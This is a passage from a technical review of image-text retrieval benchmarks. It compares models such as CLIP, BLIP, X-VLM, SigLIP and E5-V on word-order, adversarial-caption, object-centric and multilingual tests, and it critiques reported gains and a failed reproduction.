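| FLAVA | 38.8 | 26.0 | 33% | 66.4 | 46.7 | 30% |
| X-VLM | 61.0 | 45.0 | 26% | 85.5 | 70.8 | 17% |
| BLIP | 63.5 | 50.5 | 20% | 86.9 | 77.0 | 11% |

CLIP loses almost a third of its successful retrievals on COCO, which is more than a marginal drop. At K = 5 the drop is 24%, close to the drops in recall sum for ALIGN and AltCLIP. The two studies therefore mostly agree on the size of the effect but describe it differently.

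The main argument of Yuksekgonul and colleagues holds. CLIP still ranks the right image first for one in five scrambled captions, whereas a random ranking would do so for one in 5,000. Most of the information CLIP needs for this test is in the words themselves rather than their order.

When only the nouns and adjectives change places, so that "a blue ball behind a green chair" might become "a green ball behind a blue chair", BLIP's Recall@1 on COCO falls from 63.5% to 51.3%, almost as low as with full shuffling. When every word except the nouns and adjectives moves, it falls only to 57.9%. BLIP seems to lose most when properties attach to the wrong objects. CLIP's Recall@1 is about the same after either change (24.4% and 24.8%), so its loss may have more to do with ungrammatical text in general.

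Any remaining difference between the studies could come from their galleries. If only one picture shows a dog, a frisbee and a beach, those three words are enough to find it. But if one picture shows a black dog chasing a white one and another shows a white dog chasing a black one, only the order of the words separates them. All four models in the table lose a smaller share of their score on Flickr30k, which has a smaller gallery, than on COCO. But their clean scores are also higher on Flickr30k, which tends to make relative drops smaller.

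Longer captions could make retrieval either less or more sensitive to word order. They usually name more objects, which makes their collection of words more distinctive. But they also allow more mismatches between adjectives and nouns. With one adjective per noun, two of each can be paired in two ways and four of each in 24. Neither study runs a proper test, which would shuffle short and long captions of the same images, then search galleries of several sizes with each.

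### When the gallery contains the same words in another order

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also built tests that can't be solved without using word order. In COCO-Order and Flickr30k-Order, a model has to pick the original caption from five options, four of which rearrange its words, so chance is 20%. CLIP picks correctly 46% of the time on COCO and 59% on Flickr30k. They describe the models as having little or no preference for correct sentences. That is too strong for CLIP, which scores well above chance, but its scores are still low for a task that any reader would find trivial.

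Two further tests use only grammatical sentences. One swaps the objects in a relation, as in "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", and the other swaps the objects' properties. Each test has two options, so chance is 50%. CLIP scores 59% on relations, with each type of relation weighted equally, and 62% on properties. BLIP also scores 59% on relations but reaches 88% on properties, which is consistent with its large loss when adjectives and nouns are swapped.

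The researchers attribute these failures to contrastive training. A random batch of web images and their captions rarely includes two captions that use the same words for different scenes, so a model can match nearly every pair without learning about word order. They then fine-tuned CLIP on COCO, adding word-swapped captions as extra wrong answers and putting similar images in the same batch. The resulting model, NegCLIP, scores 86% on COCO-Order and 80% on relations. Fine-tuning on COCO without the word-swapped captions gives only 64% on relations, so those captions account for most of the gain on that test.

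NegCLIP's result on COCO-Order is weaker evidence that it understands scenes. A model could often pick the original caption without using the image, by choosing the most fluent one, and NegCLIP was trained to reject scrambled captions.

A model can also encode word order in its text vectors but fail to use it when comparing them with images. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), as its title indicates, locates the problem between text and images rather than within either one. If so, changing how the vectors are compared might help more than replacing the text encoder.

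### RoCOCO

In *RoCOCO*, Park, Um and colleagues (2023) added deliberately misleading items to a full retrieval gallery. For image-to-text retrieval, they added to the 25,000 original COCO captions 25,000 copies with one noun replaced in each. BLIP then ranked "A woman holding a red gun standing next to a tram" above the true caption, in which she holds an umbrella.

To choose which noun to replace, they deleted each noun in turn and measured how much the caption's vector changed. They picked the noun whose deletion had the least effect according to a majority of four models. The replacement came from the same category of words, a different category, a list of dangerous things, or a language model's general vocabulary. The table gives image-to-text Recall@1 in per cent for the same-category and general-vocabulary versions.

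| Model | Original gallery | With random words | Relative drop | With words of the same category | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, zero-shot | 56.0 | 41.4 | 26% | 43.1 | 23% |
| BLIP ViT-B, zero-shot | 70.5 | 34.8 | 51% | 48.5 | 31% |
| BLIP ViT-B, fine-tuned | 81.9 | 48.4 | 41% | 59.3 | 28% |
| BLIP ViT-L, fine-tuned | 82.4 | 64.6 | 22% | 70.5 | 14% |
| VSRN, trained on COCO | 52.7 | 45.0 | 15% | 47.4 | 10% |

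A model that couldn't tell any altered caption from its original would choose between them at random and lose about half its successes. Zero-shot BLIP ViT-B loses about that much with random words. VSRN has the smallest relative drop, but it scores lower on the original gallery than the larger fine-tuned BLIP does on the altered one. The two fine-tuned BLIP models give the fairest comparison because their scores on the original gallery are within half a point of each other. The smaller one loses almost twice as much as the larger.

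RoCOCO measures more than whether a model notices a false word. Park and colleagues also tested captions in which they deleted the chosen noun instead of replacing it. These captions are clumsy but usually not false. CLIP ViT-B/32 lost 28% of its Recall@1 with them, slightly more than the 26% it lost with random replacement words. Much of the drop may therefore come from filling the gallery with near-copies of the correct caption, whether or not they are false.

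The choice of nouns also makes the test harder than ordinary errors would. CLIP ViT-B/32 lost 23% when the researchers deleted a random word instead, and 15% when they deleted the most influential noun.

For text-to-image retrieval, they doubled the gallery by adding 5,000 altered images, made by blending in an unrelated picture or pasting a piece of one on top. CLIP ViT-L/14's Recall@1 fell from 36.1% to 25.5% when the unrelated picture made up 10% of the blend, but only to 27.8% at 20%. The fainter blend lowers recall more because it is closer to the original. A person would prefer the clean photograph, but the caption doesn't specify one and the fainter blend still shows the scene described, so many of these errors resemble the unlabelled matches discussed earlier.

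### Captions of a hundred words or more

Even the rewritten captions in COCO-FG and Flickr30k-FG are short, but three newer datasets have much longer ones. Urban1k pairs 1,000 city scenes with machine-written captions of about 100 words. DOCCI has human-written descriptions that average 136 words, and Densely Captioned Images (DCI) has more than 1,000 words per image, tied to individual regions.

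Many dual encoders can't process the full text of descriptions this long. CLIP accepts 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), two of which mark the beginning and end, and standard practice is to cut off the rest. Since a word takes at least one token, at most 75 words fit, or 55% of an average DOCCI description. DCI therefore includes summaries short enough for CLIP. SigLIP 2, from 2025, accepts only 64 tokens.

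A low score on long captions may therefore reflect the length limit rather than a failure to understand detail. Long-CLIP, a 2024 paper that extends CLIP to 248 fragments, found that even within the original limit, CLIP gains little from text after about the first 20 fragments. CLIP was trained mostly on short web captions, so it had little chance to learn to use later positions.

Embedding models built on language models largely remove the limit on caption length. Qwen3-VL-Embedding, from 2026, accepts up to 32,000 tokens, enough to process a full DCI description. When such a model beats CLIP on long captions, part of its lead may come from text that CLIP cuts off. Giving both models the same 50-word summary would show how much of the lead remains without that advantage.

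The limit would also distort a word-order test. Shuffling a 136-word description before truncating it would move words from the discarded half into the part that CLIP encodes. The shuffled caption might then name an object that the original mentioned only after the cutoff, so recall could rise even though the caption no longer made sense.

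## From everyday scenes to birds, clothes and products

COCO and Flickr30k are scene-centric collections, because most of their pictures show several people, animals or things together. In object-centric collections, each picture shows one main object, such as a bird or a pair of trousers, and the text describes its details. An online shop searches object-centric pictures, but many papers still test retrieval only on scenes. For example, *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (November 2026) used only Flickr30k and COCO for its zero-shot retrieval tests.

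### CLIP and X-VLM on five datasets

In *Scene-centric vs. Object-centric Image-Text Cross-modal Retrieval*, Hendriksen, Vakulenko and colleagues (2023) tested whether models rank the same on images of single objects as on images of scenes. They ran CLIP ViT-L/14 and X-VLM, neither fine-tuned, on COCO, Flickr30k and the test splits of three object-centric datasets. Hendriksen later led the study of four dual encoders and more detailed captions described above.

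| Dataset | Pictures in the whole dataset | Text |
|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species | Captions of at least 10 words that leave out the species and what the bird is doing |
| Fashion200k | 209,544 pictures of dresses, tops, trousers, skirts and jackets | Short descriptions of the item |
| Amazon Berkeley Objects (ABO) | One picture for each of 147,702 product listings, mostly on a white background | The description in the listing |

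X-VLM outperformed CLIP on COCO, with a Recall@10 of 67.6% for text-to-image and 84.5% for image-to-text retrieval, against 49.8% and 53.4% for CLIP. CLIP had higher recall than X-VLM on all three object-centric datasets.

| Dataset | Direction | CLIP, K = 1 | CLIP, K = 5 | CLIP, K = 10 | X-VLM, K = 1 | X-VLM, K = 5 | X-VLM, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | Text-to-image | 0.71 | 2.38 | 4.42 | 0.70 | 2.28 | 2.45 |
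| CUB-200 | Image-to-text | 1.23 | 3.40 | 5.48 | 1.16 | 2.35 | 2.45 |
| Fashion200k | Text-to-image | 3.05 | 8.56 | 12.85 | 2.80 | 6.62 | 6.70 |
| Fashion200k | Image-to-text | 3.43 | 9.82 | 14.56 | 1.84 | 3.96 | 4.04 |
| ABO | Text-to-image | 6.25 | 13.90 | 18.50 | 3.10 | 6.48 | 6.56 |
| ABO | Image-to-text | 7.99 | 18.96 | 25.57 | 3.20 | 7.42 | 7.50 |

Hendriksen and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that CLIP does better on objects because it was trained on more images and more varied ones. X-VLM also had an advantage on COCO, since its pre-training data included COCO images and captions. In their runs, CLIP beat X-VLM on Flickr30k too, in both directions and at every K. COCO is therefore the exception among the five datasets, and the results don't divide neatly into scenes and objects.

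### Harder tests and less robust models

Both models score far lower on the object-centric datasets than on the datasets of everyday scenes. A test can be harder for reasons unrelated to a model's training, so the lower scores don't by themselves show that the models are fragile.

CUB shows this most clearly. Its official test split has 5,794 photographs, or about 29 per species, and the captions describe a bird's colours and shape without naming the species. A caption may therefore fit dozens of pictures, only one of which counts as correct. A model that could work out the species from every caption but couldn't tell individual birds apart would pick one of about 29 photographs at random, so its Recall@1 would be only about 3.4%.

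CLIP's 0.71% is well below that, so ambiguity within a species can't fully explain the score. A model would score about the same by narrowing the gallery to 140 photographs, roughly five species' worth, and guessing among them. That may be a reasonable result for a caption that mentions a yellow breast and a short beak, but nobody has measured how well people do on the same task.

CLIP has much less trouble matching photographs to one another. *MIEB* (Xiao, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tested image-to-image search on the same 5,794 bird photographs, counting any other photograph of the same species as correct. CLIP ViT-L/14 ranked a correct photograph first for 73.5% of queries. The labelling rule alone can make such a good result look like failure. If only one of the roughly 28 other photographs of each species had counted, and CLIP had been equally likely to pick any of them, the same results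 would have scored about 2.6%.

Besides their subjects, the datasets differ in gallery size and in what their texts describe. A COCO annotator writes down what is visible, while a seller may mention a brand or a material that the photograph doesn't show. A low score on ABO could come from unfamiliar pictures, uninformative text or a large gallery, and the study cannot separate these causes.

A controlled comparison would change the subject of the pictures and hold these things fixed:

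- the number of images in the gallery, and the number of labelled captions for each
- the instructions given to the people who write the captions
- how closely the wrong images resemble the right one, so that a gallery with 29 similar sparrows is compared with a scene gallery that has 29 similar tennis matches
- the share of queries that people can answer correctly

If a model still did worse on birds than on tennis matches, unfamiliarity with birds would be a good explanation. Someone could test this explanation with a second model trained on more bird photographs.

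The change in the two models' ranking is better evidence than the low scores, because CLIP and X-VLM were supposed to be tested on the same captions and gallery for each dataset. Whatever makes CUB hard should make it hard for both. But this reasoning holds only if the tests ran correctly, and there are several reasons to doubt that they did.

### Percentages of very small scores

Hendriksen and colleagues describe CLIP's leads as relative gains. On CUB, they report a text-to-image Recall@1 of 0.71% against 0.70% as a 1% gain. On ABO, they report an image-to-text Recall@10 of 25.57% against 7.50% as a 241% gain.

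The two models are tied on this measure. The 1% gain is a difference of 0.01 percentage points, which would be about one query even if the test had included all 11,788 CUB images. With the official split, 0.71% is 41 successes, and ten more by luck would have raised the gain from 1% to about 26%.

The 241% gain is a real gap of 18.1 points, but the percentage exaggerates it. X-VLM leads CLIP by almost as much in text-to-image Recall@10 on COCO, 17.8 points, yet that is a gain of only 36%. The percentages differ mostly because the losing model scored much lower in the first comparison.

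The paper gives CLIP's overall image-to-text gain on Fashion200k as 83%, but the recall sum rises from 9.84 to 27.81, which is a gain of 183%.

### Ranks six to ten

When K rises from 5 to 10, CLIP's recall on the object-centric datasets increases by 2.0 to 6.6 points. X-VLM's recall increases by only 0.17 and 0.10 points on CUB, and by 0.08 points in each of the other four cases.

In a gallery of 5,794 images, filling places six to ten at random would add 0.09 points. X-VLM's ranking on CUB therefore seems almost uninformative after the fifth place, although it is far better than chance in the first five. A trained model probably wouldn't behave like this by itself. A more likely cause is test code that scored only about five candidates for each query and left the rest in arbitrary order.

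If so, X-VLM's Recall@10 is too low on all three datasets, and the largest reported gains are partly artificial. CLIP's lead on ABO doesn't depend on those Recall@10 scores. At K = 1, it scores about twice as high as X-VLM in text-to-image retrieval and 2.5 times as high in image-to-text retrieval. The evidence for CLIP at K = 1 is weaker on the other two datasets. The two models nearly tie on CUB in both directions, and CLIP leads by a quarter of a point in text-to-image retrieval on Fashion200k. All of this assumes that the fault didn't affect the top five results.

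### The failed reproduction

Hendriksen and colleagues also tried to reproduce the scores originally published for CLIP and X-VLM on COCO and Flickr30k. They counted a score as reproduced if their result was within a relative 5% of the original. Only CLIP's Recall@5 and Recall@10 on Flickr30k met this criterion. The table gives Recall@10 in per cent.

| Dataset | Direction | CLIP, published | CLIP, reproduced | X-VLM, published | X-VLM, reproduced |
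|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Text-to-image | 72.20 | 49.80 | 90.00 | 67.64 |
| COCO | Image-to-text | 88.10 | 53.41 | 96.50 | 84.50 |
| Flickr30k | Text-to-image | 95.20 | 96.15 | 96.40 | 82.48 |
| Flickr30k | Image-to-text | 99.40 | 96.84 | 99.60 | 91.10 |

On COCO, the published scores were on average about 70% higher than the reproduced ones for CLIP and about 20% higher for X-VLM. Because CLIP's scores dropped more, X-VLM's lead in image-to-text Recall@1 grew from 21% to 165%. On Flickr30k, X-VLM led in text-to-image retrieval in the published results, but CLIP led in the reproduction.

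The published CLIP scores are very probably right. *Reaching 80% Zero-Shot Accuracy with OpenCLIP*, a post about training a larger open model, lists a text-to-image Recall@5 of 61.0% on COCO for OpenAI's ViT-L/14, already higher than the reproduced Recall@10 of 49.8%.

Hendriksen and colleagues argue that the differences must come from how the images and texts were loaded and processed, since nobody trained the models further. But they also report randomly selecting one caption per image, where the standard protocol uses all five, and they don't discuss this as a possible cause.

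That choice should hardly change text-to-image recall, because the gallery stays the same and the queries are a random fifth of the usual ones. In image-to-text retrieval, each image has only one labelled caption, in a gallery a fifth of the usual size. This makes the two directions symmetric, so image-to-text recall should fall to about the text-to-image level.

CLIP's results on Flickr30k fit this well. Its text-to-image Recall@10 hardly changes, and its image-to-text score drops to almost the same value. On COCO, the choice of one caption could explain a fall in image-to-text Recall@10 from 88% to about 72%, but not the further fall to 53%. It also can't explain the 22-point fall in text-to-image recall.

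Something else must have gone wrong with COCO, and data loading is a plausible cause. In both directions, CLIP's Recall@10 is about 70% to 75% of what one caption per image should give. Attaching the wrong caption to somewhat more than a quarter of the images would lower the scores by roughly that much. This is only a guess, but such a fault would fit the researchers' explanation and also explain CLIP's normal results on Flickr30k. The later study of caption detail also reports unusually low COCO scores for CLIP, so the problem may have persisted.

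X-VLM and CLIP were probably not tested on the same Flickr30k queries. With one caption per image, there would be 1,000 queries, and every recall score would be a multiple of 0.1%. X-VLM's text-to-image score of 82.48% isn't, but it equals exactly 4,124 successes in 5,000, which suggests that all five captions were used. Its image-to-text score is also well above its text-to-image score, as is usual with five captions. CLIP's score of 96.15% doesn't match a whole number of successes in either 1,000 or 5,000 queries. This difference in queries would give X-VLM an unfair advantage in image-to-text retrieval and help explain its 165% lead.

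X-VLM's lower scores may also have a simpler explanation. Its developers used its cross-encoder to reorder a short list of candidates, while Hendriksen and colleagues describe ranking by cosine similarity alone. If they left out the cross-encoder, they tested a weaker system than the published one, on both objects and scenes.

The finding that X-VLM outperforms CLIP on COCO still holds, because the published scores also show it. CLIP's lead on product pictures is plausible, but the only evidence for it is a single run of code that gave wrong results elsewhere.

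### Scenes, clothes and news in a larger benchmark

Newer benchmarks let researchers compare many more models and check whether their rankings change with the kind of picture. MIEB (Massive Image Embedding Benchmark), the source of the bird results above, has 130 tasks in 38 languages. Xiao and colleagues ran 50 models on it, and none was best in every category of task.

MIEB includes COCO, Flickr30k and Fashion200k, so it can serve as a second comparison of scenes and objects. It also includes VisualNews, a collection of captioned press photographs. The main metric is nDCG@10, the discounted cumulative gain of the first ten results divided by the highest possible value. A query with one labelled match scores 100 if the match ranks first, 63 if second, 29 if tenth and zero if lower. The table gives text-to-image scores for six models.

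| Model | COCO | Flickr30k | Fashion200k | VisualNews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP large, fine-tuned on COCO | 73.9 | 90.3 | 9.4 | 16.3 |
| Voyage Multimodal 3 | 70.4 | 93.8 | 5.5 | 16.9 |
| SigLIP so400m, 384 pixels | 68.9 | 91.3 | 19.7 | 36.5 |
| E5-V | 68.1 | 89.8 | 1.0 | 13.0 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14 | 65.6 | 88.4 | 14.2 | 44.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 52.7 | 79.3 | 2.6 | 37.4 |

The six models form 15 pairs. Only two pairs change order between COCO and Flickr30k, but six do between COCO and Fashion200k, and eleven do between COCO and VisualNews, so the COCO ranking is wrong for most pairs on news pictures. CLIP from 2021 is last on COCO and second on VisualNews. Another choice of models would give other counts, but these reversals are too large to be noise.

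Press captions often name people and places, and models trained on a lot of web text have had more chances to learn those names. This would explain why CLIP and OpenCLIP do well on VisualNews. BLIP, by contrast, was fine-tuned on COCO, whose captions describe scenes without naming anybody.

The Fashion200k results support only part of the 2023 finding. BLIP, which was trained on COCO much like X-VLM, loses its lead over SigLIP and OpenCLIP when the pictures show clothes. But it still beats the original CLIP ViT-L/14 by 9.4 to 2.6, so training on COCO doesn't necessarily make a model worse than CLIP at finding clothes.

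MIEB's tasks also differ in difficulty. Its Fashion200k task searches about 202,000 images, 40 times as many as COCO's, and VisualNews has more than half a million. SigLIP's fall from 68.9 to 19.7 therefore doesn't measure how much worse it understands clothes than scenes. Models can still be compared within a column because they all search the same gallery.

E5-V is a multimodal language model fine-tuned on pairs of texts, without images. It leads CLIP ViT-L/14 by 15 points on COCO. In the image-to-image test on birds, however, it finds the right species for only 42.9% of photographs, against CLIP's 73.5%. Xiao and colleagues found that other embedding models built on language models also did poorly at telling apart bird species and dog breeds. They suggest that these models need larger-scale contrastive training on images.

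### MMEB and its successor

*VLM2Vec* (2024) introduced another broad suite, MMEB (Massive Multimodal Embedding Benchmark). It combines 36 datasets for classification, visual question answering, retrieval and visual grounding (finding the part of an image that a text refers to). In every task, the model receives an instruction and a query and has to rank the right answer first among a set of candidates. The number of candidates is a compromise, since a long list takes a lot of compute to process and a short one makes the test too easy.

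For many models on the MMEB leaderboard, the average score isn't zero-shot. According to *Spectral Disentanglement and Enhancement* (2026), 20 of the 36 datasets come with training data and the other 16 are held out. Training on those 20 can raise a model's average relative to CLIP's simply because they make up more than half of the benchmark, so the scores on the 16 held-out datasets are the ones to compare.

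The order of models also changes from dataset to dataset within a single type of task. *Explore More, Learn Better* (2025) lists how often each model ranked the right answer first on each dataset. The percentages below are for three untuned models on four of the classification datasets.

| Model | ImageNet | N24News | Hateful Memes | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 55.8 | 34.7 | 51.1 | 50.7 |
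| SigLIP | 45.4 | 13.9 | 47.2 | 64.3 |
| BLIP-2 | 10.3 | 36.0 | 49.6 | 52.1 |

SigLIP leads BLIP-2 by 35 points on ImageNet but trails it by 22 on N24News, a set of news items sorted by topic. SigLIP trails CLIP on three of the four datasets but leads it by almost 14 points on VOC2007, a set of photographs of common objects. In MIEB, by contrast, the largest SigLIP model averages 70.8% on zero-shot classification, ahead of CLIP ViT-L/14 at 62.1%. The models may differ in size, but the instructions and task format probably also affect the results.

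MMEB-V2, the successor to MMEB, has 78 datasets and adds videos and scanned documents. In results that Zhou and colleagues compiled in August 2026, Ops-MM-embedding-v1 scores 64.6 overall and VLM2Vec-V2 scores 59.3. Both models have 2 billion parameters. VLM2Vec-V2 still leads by 0.3 points on one group of image tasks and by 4.8 points on one group of video tasks. WeMM-Embedding, a newer model of the same size, averages 77.9 and beats both in every group.

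Large leads on MMEB-V2 thus tend to hold across its task groups, at least among models of similar design, but they may not hold on an individual dataset. The WeMM model with 9 billion parameters beats the one with 4 billion in all but one of the groups, yet it did worse at image-to-text retrieval in the earlier table of leading models. The average is therefore of little use to someone who only needs to find captions for everyday photographs.

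### The same photographs in 36 languages

Multilingual tests can come closer to a controlled comparison because they can keep the pictures the same while changing the language of the captions. *Crossmodal-3600* (Thapliyal, Pont-Tuset and colleagues, 2022), the XM3600 test mentioned earlier, contains 3,600 photographs from regions where 36 languages are spoken. People captioned every photograph directly in each language, which avoids the odd phrasing of translations.

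The order of models depends heavily on the language. The table gives text-to-image nDCG@10 from MIEB for five of the models compared above.

| Model | English | German | Greek | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP large, fine-tuned on COCO | 75.0 | 30.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Voyage Multimodal 3 | 74.7 | 85.6 | 24.6 | 18.6 |
| SigLIP so400m, 384 pixels | 72.3 | 72.0 | 4.7 | 0.2 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14 | 71.2 | 58.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
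| E5-V | 69.2 | 83.5 | 69.7 | 58.9 |

E5-V is last in English and first by a wide margin in Greek and Bengali. The gallery is the same for each language, so its size can't explain the reversal. BLIP and OpenCLIP score close to zero in Bengali because they can hardly process it, so comparing them there would be as uninformative as comparing 0.71% with 0.70% on CUB.

The same thing happens across the whole benchmark. Among the 20 models with the best overall averages, OpenCLIP ViT-bigG/14 ranks first on the main set of retrieval tasks but 13th on multilingual retrieval. E5-V ranks 17th on the main set but first on multilingual retrieval, with an average of 66.6. A shorter summary in the same paper gives E5-V 74.3 instead. Xiao and colleagues don't explain the difference, but the model families listed in the summary come in the same order.

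Even with identical photographs, a model's scores in two languages can differ for reasons other than its ability in each language. *PaLI-3 Vision Language Models* (2023) reports that a large SigLIP model reaches an image-to-text Recall@1 of 79.3% in German but only 52.6% in English on XM3600. Voyage's model and E5-V also score higher in German than in English on these photographs, and it is unlikely that all three models are better at German.

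The German captions are probably more specific. On another multilingual test, with pictures from Flickr30k and COCO, both models score higher in English than in German (89.9 and 80.5 for Voyage's model, 86.6 and 80.7 for E5-V). Thapliyal and colleagues aimed for a consistent style across languages, but separate groups wrote the captions, and one group may well have included more detail. Changing the language therefore also changes the difficulty of the captions, much as changing the subject does between COCO and CUB.

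Comparing two models in the same language avoids this, as long as the comparison doesn't rest on ratios alone. *PaLI-3 Vision Language Models* also tests an image encoder trained by classification. SigLIP's image-to-text Recall@1 is four times as high as that encoder's in Bengali (22.7% against 5.7%), but only 2.2 times as high in Finnish (70.4% against 32.6%). The absolute gap is larger in Finnish, at 38 percentage points compared with 17 in Bengali.
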